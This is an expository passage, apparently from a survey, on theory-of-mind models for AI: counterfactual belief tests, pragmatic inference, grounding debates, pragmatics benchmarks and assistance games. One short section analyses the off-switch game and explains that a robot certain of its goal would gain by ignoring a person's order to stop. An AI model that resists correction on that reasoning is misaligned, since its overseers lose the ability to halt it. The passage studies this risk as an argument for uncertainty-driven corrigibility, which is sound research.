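Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, use the word "counterfactual" in a still looser sense. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes video and text, to answer questions about people who had filmed their own activities with a wearable camera. The questions asked about the person's goal, belief or next action. During training, the model saw each clip in its real order and also with its frames shuffled. Correct answers to the real clip earned a bonus if

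p > μ × p̃

where p is the share of correct answers with the real order, p̃ is the share with the shuffled order, and μ is a constant. The bonus is meant to reward answers that depend on the order of events, so that the model can't succeed by recognising a single telling action.

| Model | Questions like those in training | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.67% | 51.67% |
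| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.67% | 52.50% |
| With the bonus for real order | 84.67% | 57.50% |

People scored 83.33% on the questions like those in training. Nearly all of the model's improvement on these questions came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the bonus added three correct answers out of 150. On the new kinds of question, which came from 120 other videos, the bonus added about six. It raised the score for beliefs from 74% to 82%, but the score for goals fell from 98% to 94%. When Hou and colleagues doubled the bonus, the model did slightly worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

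The model can also earn the bonus while doing worse on the real order than on the shuffled one. The main result uses a μ of 0.8, so getting 50% right with the real order and 60% right with the shuffled one is enough. Shuffling a clip also doesn't change what the person believes or wants. If the clip showed Anna taking the mug out of the cabinet before opening the door, the events would be impossible, but she wouldn't have known anything different. The method may teach a model to pay attention to the order of events, which it needs for following beliefs, but it doesn't train the model to predict what someone would have done with a different belief or goal.

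### Changing what a character knows or wants

Several test sets from 2026 come closer to changing a mental state. *DialToM* (2026) takes a conversation and a description of what one speaker thinks or feels, and has a language model write a contrary description that is clearly false. These false descriptions seem to serve as wrong answers, so the model being tested only has to reject them, without working out what would follow if they were true. SocialMind-Change, introduced in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026), tests intervention rather than counterfactual reasoning, since a model has to choose what to say so that people's mental states develop in a desired direction over several linked scenes.

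The kitchen story could test the counterfactual itself. Given that Anna went to the shelf, the model must predict where she would have gone if she had seen the mug being put in the drawer. In a second version, Anna first says that she is hungry and doesn't want tea, then goes to the shelf by mistake. The counterfactual changes what she saw in the same way, but the answer should now be the cabinet. A model that only tracks the mug will answer "the drawer" both times.

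Even this could turn out to be a test of keeping track of objects. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes checking this by giving a model an explicit record of the events in each story and seeing which questions it still gets wrong. Those questions are better candidates for testing reasoning about beliefs, intentions and counterfactuals.

It is also hard to establish the right answers, because nobody can observe what a real person would have done. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes this point about counterfactual estimates in general. The writer of a story can make the answer obvious, as with the hungry Anna, but this leaves out the uncertain cases in which people's judgments differ. Researchers who write the program controlling a simulated character can instead rerun the same evening with the same goal and the same random numbers, change only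 what she saw, and record where she goes.

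## Semantic understanding of actions and words

So far, Ben has mostly had to predict movements, such as Anna's walk to the shelf. But much of what people do to each other can't be identified from movement alone. If Anna says "leave now", she may be ordering Ben out of the kitchen or joking about the biscuit in his hand, and the order and the joke might sound much the same on a recording. To tell them apart, Ben needs semantic understanding, one of the three abilities that Yue and colleagues list.

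### One movement, several actions

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) divides every action into two parts. The physical carrier is what a camera or microphone could record, such as a spoken sentence, a gesture or a hand moving a cup. The mental content is what the person means by it, such as a request, a threat or an apology. The words "Leave now" can be an order or a joke. The same content can also have several carriers. For example, Anna can comfort Ben by speaking to him, making a gesture or sitting closer.

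Fei and Zhao use the two parts in different transitions:

- Physical: p(next physical state | physical state, mental state, carrier)
- Mental: p(next mental state | physical state, mental state, carrier, content)

The physical transition leaves out the content because an intention has no physical effect until someone acts on it. When Anna speaks or moves to comfort Ben, the carrier already covers the effect on the room. The physical transition does include the mental state, because other people may be acting at the same moment for their own reasons.

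Content still affects the physical world, but after a delay. Anna can say "leave now" as an order or as a joke. The sound waves are similar, and Ben is standing in the same place just after hearing either one. But a moment later he walks out if he thinks she is angry, or laughs if he thinks she is teasing him. A model that doesn't represent the content would have to make the same forecast in both cases.

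Taken literally, the mental transition lets Ben's next state depend on what Anna really meant, which he can't observe. If she is joking and he doesn't realise it, he will leave. Anna knows she was joking, so her own state can depend directly on the content, but Ben's has to depend on the carrier and on how he interprets it. Fei and Zhao allow for such interpretations in another part of their model, which generates what each person infers about the others. In their example, Alice knows Jack expected a prize, so when she sees him crying she infers disappointment. Bob knows Jack has just escaped danger, so he infers relief.

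In another of their examples, a robot silently moves a misplaced medicine bottle. They call this efficient but "socially unsafe" if the user doesn't know why the bottle moved. Suppose the robot takes Anna's medicine from the kitchen to the bathroom. This helps her if she forgot to put it away, but if she left it by the kettle as a reminder, the robot has interfered and she may miss a dose. The robot meant to help in both cases, so knowing the actor's intention is not enough to tell what the action means to the other person.

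The content of actions and words matters much less when people aren't responding to each other. Ben can predict Anna's walk to the shelf from her belief and her goal, without considering what she means by walking. Fei and Zhao likewise say that a robot hand can close around a cup without any model of minds, but that a household assistant needs one to decide whether handing over the cup would be helpful or rude. A mental world model therefore needs semantic understanding mainly when people react to what they think an action means, as they do in nearly all conversation.

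### How a listener works out what a speaker means

If Anna says "I ate some of the biscuits", Ben will probably conclude that some are left, although the sentence would also be true if she had eaten them all. Linguists call this kind of unstated conclusion an implicature. Pragmatics is the study of how context adds to the literal meaning of words.

The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2012), explains implicatures by treating speech as a choice between things that the speaker could have said. It has three parts:

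1. A **literal listener** rules out the states in which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps to what was probable beforehand.
2. A **speaker** tends to choose the utterance that would best lead a literal listener to the truth.
3. A **pragmatic listener** hears the utterance and uses Bayes' rule to infer which state would have led the speaker to choose it.

In symbols:

L₀(state | utterance) ∝ truth(utterance, state) × P(state)

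S(utterance | state) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(state | utterance) − cost])

L₁(state | utterance) ∝ S(utterance | state) × P(state)

Truth is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 otherwise. The cost is the effort of saying the utterance. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative utterances, just as β in the softmax rule sets how reliably Anna picks the best action.

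Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that Anna ate some but not all of the biscuits and that she ate them all. She can say "some" or "all", neither utterance has a cost, and α is 1.

| What Anna ate | Literal listener hears "some" | Literal listener hears "all" | Chance that she says "some" | Chance that she says "all" | Pragmatic listener hears "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
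| All | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 |

When α is 1 and there are no costs, the speaker's probabilities are proportional to the literal listener's. If Anna ate everything, the literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 0.5 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all", so she says "some" a third of the time. If she left a few, only "some" is true, so she always says it. When Ben hears "some", he divides 1 by 1 + 1/3 and gets a 0.75 probability that there are biscuits left.

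A larger α strengthens the conclusion, to 0.83 when α is 2 and 0.94 when it is 4. Ben could also reason about a speaker who expects him to draw the implicature. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) defines the model for any number of such rounds. A second round raises the figure from 0.75 to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.875. These rounds involve beliefs about beliefs, as in the I-POMDP, but here the first round makes the biggest difference.

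The answer also depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose Ben tells a friend that Anna ate some of the biscuits. If he only saw her take one and never looked in the tin, he would say "some" whether or not any were left. A friend who knows this should keep the probability that some are left at 0.5. A friend who thinks there is an even chance that Ben looked should put it at 0.6.

Frank and Goodman tested the model with simple shapes. Suppose the shapes are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which would have left no doubt, so the blue square is more likely. With equal priors, the model gives a probability of 0.6 for the blue square and 0.4 for the circle. Of the 745 participants, 206 chose words as speakers, 263 interpreted words as listeners, and 276 provided a measure of how much each object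 stood out, which served as the prior. The model's predictions closely matched the listeners' judgments.

This version covers only speakers who want to convey a plain fact. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* describes extensions that cover irony, exaggeration and metaphor by having the listener also infer the speaker's goals. If Anna says she has told Ben a thousand times to leave her mug alone, the literal number is absurd. A listener who allows that she may want to express annoyance can conclude that she has told him several times and is fed up.

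The calculation is inverse planning applied to a sentence instead of a walk, so understanding an utterance overlaps with inferring beliefs and goals. It also requires knowing what the words conventionally mean and what else the speaker could have said.

### What makes a statement about a belief true

Somebody else might also tell Ben, "She thinks it might be in the cabinet." Whether this is true depends on Anna's beliefs, not on where the mug is. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) gives such sentences exact truth conditions. Each expression of belief has a threshold, and the sentence is true if the believer's probability for the claim reaches it.

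| Expression | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Could, might | 0.20 |
| May | 0.30 |
| Likely | 0.70 |
| Believes | 0.75 |
| Should | 0.80 |
| Must, certain | 0.95 |

Suppose Anna assigns a probability of 0.75 to the mug being on the shelf, 0.22 to the cabinet and 0.03 to the drawer. Then she believes it is on the shelf, and she also thinks it might be in the cabinet, because "might" replaces the threshold for "believes" with its own. She doesn't know that the mug is on the shelf, however sure she is, because knowing something requires it to be true.

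The model estimates Anna's probabilities by inverse planning, then rates each statement by how much better her actions fit if the statement is true:

rating = P(actions | true) / [P(actions | true) + P(actions | false)]

Suppose Anna glances at the cabinet on her way to the shelf. The probability that she would do this is 0.6 if she thinks the mug might be in the cabinet and 0.2 if she doesn't. The statement that she thinks so then gets a rating of 0.75. A statement with no evidence either way gets 0.5.

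To test the model, Ying and colleagues showed people 20 animations of a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes. One group wrote sentences about what the player believed at that moment or had believed at the start. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. The table gives each system's correlation with the average human rating.

| System | All statements | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
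|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Full model, assuming the player doesn't plan ahead | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Full model, assuming the player's beliefs are always true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. Both people and the model then lowered their ratings for "The player believes that box 3 is empty". They lowered their ratings less for the claim that the player had initially believed this, since the player could have changed their mind after seeing box 2. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to statements that people found very unlikely, so it seems to have given too little weight to evidence against them.

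GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and part of their difficulty may have been following the scene. GPT-4o reached only 0.28 with an image and a plain list of moves, and 0.48 when the text also included which boxes the player was passing or approaching. Its best version also received human ratings of the other statements about the same animation.

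The comparison somewhat favours the full model because Ying and colleagues chose its thresholds to fit the human ratings, though they report that it kept its advantage even when they chose parameters that fit badly. Both multimodal models date from 2024. As in the food-truck experiment, the correlations measure only agreement with observers.

The model also relies on a small language model to translate English into its formal notation. The translation was equivalent to the correct one for 91% of the sentences when the notation had terms such as "believes" and "might", but for only 42% when the notation expressed everything as comparisons of probabilities. Both notations can express the same claims, so the terms that match ordinary English made the translation much easier.

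### Whether text alone can yield meaning

In both of these models, researchers specified when each word applies. A language model has to learn this from its training data, which in the simplest case is only text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it can't be learned from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A system trained only on form has no examples of what the form relates to.

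Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk. But one day the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world, so Bender and Koller think it could not give useful advice.

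Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill took the opposing view in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. The role of "mug" includes the facts that people drink from mugs, that mugs resemble cups and that they break when dropped. Reference can't be all there is to meaning, because many meaningful words don't stand for any object. On this view, deciding whether a language model grasps meaning requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, not just looking at its training data.

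Some later replies defend the idea that a language model's words can refer to things in the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word refers to something because of its history of use in a community. People who know little about a long-dead mathematician can still refer to him because their use of his name traces back to people who knew him. A language model's words might refer for the same reason, since the words in the texts it learned from have such histories. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a related argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They add that giving a model a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for its internal states to refer to the world.

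William Merrill and colleagues studied a formal version of the problem in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They asked whether a system could learn to imitate understanding if it could find out only which expressions are equivalent. They showed that it can if every expression has the same value in every context, but that the task can become impossible for any computer program if values change with context. Their languages are much simpler than English, but the result suggests that context is a likely source of difficulty. For example, the time meant by "leave now" depends on when it is said.

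These positions make different predictions, some of which researchers can test:

- If Bender and Koller are right, a system trained only on text should fail when it has to connect familiar words to a new physical situation.
- If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a system that has learned a concept should use it consistently across definitions, examples and inferences, and its internal states should be related in roughly the way that people's concepts are.
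- If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference depends on the history of the words, so how well a system answers questions can't settle whether its words refer.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tried something close to the first test. They used a text drawing of a grid to show language models what "left" meant, then checked whether the models could apply "right" in a similar grid. Small models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, generalised to several words it hadn't been shown. This suggests that it had already learned from text how directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to apply those relations to a scene. The result doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the examples supplied a connection that ordinary text lacks, and the scene was itself made of text.

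Leading models are also now trained on more than text, including images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, so their successes are weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. In practice, a mental world model has to use words such as "believes" and "wants" correctly when it deals with people. Researchers need to measure whether a system does this, because they can't determine it from either side's theory alone.

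### Correct definitions and wrong uses

One such measurement, from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), compares what a model can define with what it can apply. The paper argues that a few exam questions per concept are enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a language model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, a good exam result is much weaker evidence that it understands them.

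Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't fit the scheme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often each model failed to apply the concepts it had defined correctly.

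| Task | Average failure rate | Lowest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the first row, a rate of 1 means guessing, so 0.55 means the models answered about 72% of these questions correctly. This is well above chance but surprisingly poor for concepts they had just defined.

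The results count against the models under both Piantadosi and Hill's view of meaning and Bender and Koller's. If the meaning of a concept is its role, a system whose definition and examples contradict each other has learned only part of that role. The same weakness would matter in a model of Anna, because a system could define a false belief correctly and still fail to recognise that she has one.

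The claim that no human would make these mistakes is less well supported. Plenty of students can recite a definition but then misapply it, whereas the framework assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Some test items were also hard to judge. For example, experts had to decide whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current failure rates may be much lower.

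### Irony, indirect requests and humour

Recognising what somebody implies is a more direct test of semantic understanding. "The kitchen is a bit warm" can be a request to open a window, and a listener who takes it literally will agree and do nothing. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight language models on multiple-choice questions about such utterances, 943 in English and 943 in Chinese. Some questions used short scenes written for the purpose, and others used dialogue, including 60 longer passages per language from a television comedy. Ten native speakers of each language answered the questions about the longer passages.

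The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English for the four best models. "Broken rules" covers cases where a speaker implies something by breaking a rule of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer to avoid a question.

| | Indirect requests, short scenes | Irony, TV dialogue | Broken rules, TV dialogue | Humour, TV dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | – | 85.0 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
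| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.7 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.3 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 26.7 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash outscored the native speakers in every English category the speakers were tested on. Llama-3.3-70B did nearly as well on indirect requests in short scenes but got fewer than half of the television questions right. All eight models did worse on the television dialogue than on short scenes testing the same three skills, so a high score on short scenes does not reliably predict how well a model will handle a longer conversation.

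Memory could explain some of Gemini's success. The English short scenes come from a set published in 2023, which may have been in its training data. But Gemini averaged 94.7% on newly adapted Chinese versions, compared with 97.5% on the English ones, so remembering the exact wording can't be the main reason. It is harder to rule out memory on the humour questions, because the correct answer is the original punchline from *The Big Bang Theory*, and Cao and colleagues kept the dialogue when they changed the names and shortened the scenes. The human baseline also comes from a small group of participants, all from the University of Cambridge.

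The models' most common mistake was to take an utterance literally, which accounted for about 79% of their errors on the English short scenes. On the television dialogue, people also made literal errors, but these were a smaller share of people's errors than of the models'. The difference was greatest for irony in Chinese, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's.

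Cao and colleagues also asked the models to think about the speaker's mental state before answering. This reduced the share of errors that came from reading the words literally, while a general instruction to reason step by step slightly increased it. But models that avoided the literal reading often chose a different wrong one. Thinking about the speaker raised Llama-3.3-70B's average in English from 66.8% to 70.6% and lowered Gemini's from 93.5% to 91.8%. Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the models may do better in normal use.

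### When the context changes what a question means

A model can sometimes recognise irony or a polite request from the wording. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) removes this cue by keeping the words the same and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to his daughter while she is playing a game. When a panicked student says it to her classmates, it implies that she hasn't done hers. The wrong answers are meanings the question could have in other situations, so a model has to use the context to choose the right one.

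GPT-4o wrote the situations and the intended meanings, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 whose meaning at least four out of five people agreed on. From these they selected 400 hard cases. People averaged 88% on the hard cases. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. GPT-5 scored 62%. The paper's introduction lists GPT-4o as the best model, at 76%, but its table lists GPT-4o at 62%.

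Arai and Ren's choice of cases exaggerates this gap. They favoured cases where models disagreed with people, or where people rejected the meaning GPT-4o intended. People chose GPT-4o's intended meaning in only 27% of the hard cases, compared with 94% of the rest. A high human score was also nearly guaranteed, because a case counted only if most people agreed on it. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set. The hard cases are therefore more useful for studying how models misread people than for estimating how often they do.

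In these cases, the models often read too much into a question, the opposite of the literal mistakes that Cao and colleagues found. They were especially prone to interpreting questions as hostile. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, while the model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a request, while the model interpreted it as an apology.

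In the rational speech act model, a listener who hears contempt in an offer to carry shopping has given too high a prior to unkind goals. The words and the scene are compatible with contempt, but most people who make this offer mean to help. A listener who takes words too literally has given too little weight to goals other than stating a fact. Both mistakes lead to wrong predictions of how people will react, and a household robot that heard insults in offers of help could do more damage than one that missed a hint.

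Arai and Ren found that weaker models did better when prompted to avoid conclusions that the context didn't support, to assume good intentions, and to consider in turn the question, the context and the speaker's aim. GPT-5-nano's score rose from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, but larger models' scores hardly changed. A listener who is still unsure can ask what the speaker meant, although Arai and Ren point out that this is often unwelcome when the speaker has been indirect out of politeness.

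## Learning about a mind through active interaction

Asking what somebody meant is a simple case of active interaction. People also learn about each other just by watching, as when Ben sees Anna walk to the shelf and infers that she wants her mug. If he then tells her that the mug has moved, he is acting on that inference but not trying to learn more. If he holds up the mug and the biscuit tin to see which one she reaches for, he is acting in order to learn.

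Learning about physical objects sometimes requires active interaction too. A robot may have to lift a closed box to find out how heavy it is. So neither active interaction nor counterfactual reasoning separates mental world models from physical ones. But while a box weighs the same whether or not anyone is testing it, Anna may notice that somebody is trying to learn about her, and she can then help them, mislead them or change her mind.

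### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a household robot watches Anna open the cabinet and makes the same assumptions as Ben, so it is about 80% sure that she wants a biscuit and not her mug. It can fetch one of the two for her. The right item scores +1 and the wrong one scores −1. If the robot guesses biscuits, its expected score, using the probability before rounding, is

0.804 × 1 + 0.196 × (−1) ≈ 0.61

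The robot could also ask her first, but interrupting her lowers its score by 0.1. If she always answers truthfully, the robot always fetches the right item and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.

The value of information is how much learning something before deciding raises the expected score. To calculate it, the robot works out the best action after each possible answer, averages the expected scores over the answers, and subtracts the best score it could expect without asking. Anna's answer raises the expected score by 0.39, or by 0.29 after subtracting the penalty for asking.

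Asking becomes less useful as the robot grows more confident. At confidence p, a guess has an expected score of 2p − 1. This equals the 0.90 expected from asking when p is 0.95, so above that level the robot should fetch the biscuits without asking. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the robot were choosing between two bottles of medicine and the wrong one scored −5, a guess at 80% confidence would have an expected score of −0.18, and asking would be better until confidence reached 98%.

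Asking is less useful when the answer may be wrong. Suppose Anna is only half listening and answers correctly 90% of the time. A robot that follows her answer scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70, which still beats guessing. If she is right only 80% of the time, asking is useless because the robot would fetch biscuits whatever she said. Even after hearing "mug", it would put the probability of biscuits at 0.51. With these scores, asking beats guessing only if she is right more than about 85% of the time.

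The robot could also wait a few seconds until Anna takes out what she came for. It would then know what she wanted without having interrupted her, but it would be too late to fetch it for her.

Watching someone is often enough to infer their goals, as the maze and food-truck experiments showed. It fails when different goals lead to the same behaviour. If Anna already knows that the mug is in the cabinet with the biscuits, she will open that cabinet whichever of the two she wants. Asking her what she wants distinguishes the two goals immediately, but the agent still has to make assumptions about her, because the contrary Anna might also name the opposite of what she wants.

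### Sharing a goal that only one player knows

The robot has a reason to ask Anna only because its score depends on what she really wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this dependence into a formal model now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ)

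The parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Since the robot's reward is the person's actual reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching θ to the robot. The reward function doesn't need separate terms for learning or teaching.

In an assistance game, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning tries to help that person get coffee. If it instead adopted the person's reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

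Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive to teach with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

If θ is 0.49, staples are slightly better, so a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would then use the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

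Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A robot that takes this choice as a plain display of her preferences would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that, in general, what the robot should believe after an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals.

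Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot did better after a demonstration designed to teach, which passed through several rewarding areas, than after an expert's demonstration, which went straight to the best area and stayed there. It learned most when it assumed that the demonstrator made some mistakes. If it assumed perfect choices, many goals predicted the same path, and if it assumed random choices, the path gave no information about the goal.

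The game is hard to solve in general, because the robot has to plan for every θ that might be true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to an ordinary POMDP, in which the robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about θ. The proof concerns the best pair of strategies the two could agree on in advance. Anna and a new robot have no such agreement, so the robot might miss a hint she meant as a lesson.

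### Why uncertainty makes correction useful

The same uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose it announces that it is fetching biscuits, and Anna can say "stop". If she does, it does nothing and scores 0. If she stops it whenever she wants the mug, and only then, its expected score is 0.80, compared with 0.61 if it ignored her. Listening raises its score because her objection is evidence about the reward they share.

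She may object by mistake or fail to object when she should. If she makes each kind of mistake with probability e, the robot's expected score is 0.80 − e, so obeying is better as long as she is wrong less than about 20% of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses a similar problem, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off.

This guarantee doesn't hold if the robot is certain about Anna's goal. It then gains nothing from letting her stop it, and if she sometimes errs, it expects to do better by carrying on. That is harmless when the robot is right, but it may also be certain because its designers left the true goal off its list. If the list contains only the mug and the biscuits, and Anna opened the cabinet to check whether Ben had finished the biscuits, no answer or objection will lead the robot to the truth. The incentive to accept correction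 therefore depends on the robot allowing for the possibility that her goal is not on the list.

The argument also assumes that the person has no reason to mislead the robot. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves several people whose payoffs may differ widely. In one of their games, each person shows which options they prefer, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. If Anna and Ben shared such a robot, Ben might exaggerate his love of biscuits to outweigh her wish for tea. He would have to pass up something he liked better to do this convincingly, and Fickinger and colleagues study how far this sacrifice discourages people from misleading the robot.

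### From test drives to building houses

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues showed early on how an agent can act in order to learn about a person, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016). An attentive driver and a distracted one may look alike on an open road, so an autonomous car that only watches learns little about which kind of driver is nearby. In their simulations, the car could edge towards the other driver's lane and see whether the driver made room. To choose its movements, it used its ordinary driving objective plus a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. With people in a driving simulator, this gave better estimates of the driver's style than watching did. It also made the other driver react to a manoeuvre meant to test them.

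The car had to distinguish only a few types of driver, and early assistance games were similarly small, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) applied the idea to a version of Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the person does. Both gain a point for each block that either of them places or removes correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

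PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with a system in which a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible actions and choose one. The table shows results with a simulated person on houses not used in training.

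| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate an expert human helper, which resembles an early stage of chatbot training. When paired with a more realistic simulated person, this assistant built about 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. Real players rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player removed a single block, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

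These results depend on a good simulation of the person. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward finished houses much faster than people but predicted people's actions badly. Builders trained only to imitate people predicted individual actions well but worked too slowly, perhaps because small errors accumulated. Training with a combination of the two produced the best assistants. The human data came from five people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for someone who builds unusually.

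AssistanceZero can move, place blocks and break them, but it can't ask questions. Most of its success therefore comes from watching and responding. It could place a block to test what the player wants, since the player may remove it, but the results don't show how often it builds for that reason.

Fung and colleagues want AI agents to ask users for clarification, but ordinary chatbot training does little to encourage this. People usually rate a single reply, and a confident guess may earn a better rating than a question. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on whole conversations instead. The model wouldn't be given the user's task at the start, and a second model that was given the task would judge whether the conversation had completed it. An early question could then be rewarded for helping to complete the task several messages later. This is a proposal, and their experiments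 cover only the building game.

### Predicting a partner without adapting

An accurate forecast of what someone will do is useful only if it affects one's own choices. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict another agent "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to it "functional" theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible response would have earned and the reward the system received, added up over every round:

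regret = Σ (best reward − actual reward)

The simplest test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A system that chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0. It could have won every round, so its regret is 1 per round. The last column of the table shows what the regret would have been if the system had chosen the best reply to its own predictions.

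| System | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost every move its opponent made but played hardly better than chance. Choosing evenly among the moves is sensible against a skilled stranger, because nobody can exploit it, but not against an opponent who has played rock for 50 rounds. Training models to follow instructions tended to make their predictions slightly worse and their play better. Riemer and colleagues think this is because such training rewards good decisions, whereas the original training rewards predicting what comes next in a text.

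These models date from 2023 and the gap may now be much smaller, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the "knowing-doing gap" as a serious criticism of theory-of-mind tests. The experiment is also weak evidence about minds, because the opponent had no beliefs or goals that mattered and a program that counted past moves did best. Adapting to a partner and predicting one are separate skills, but a rule describing the partner's behaviour can be enough for both.

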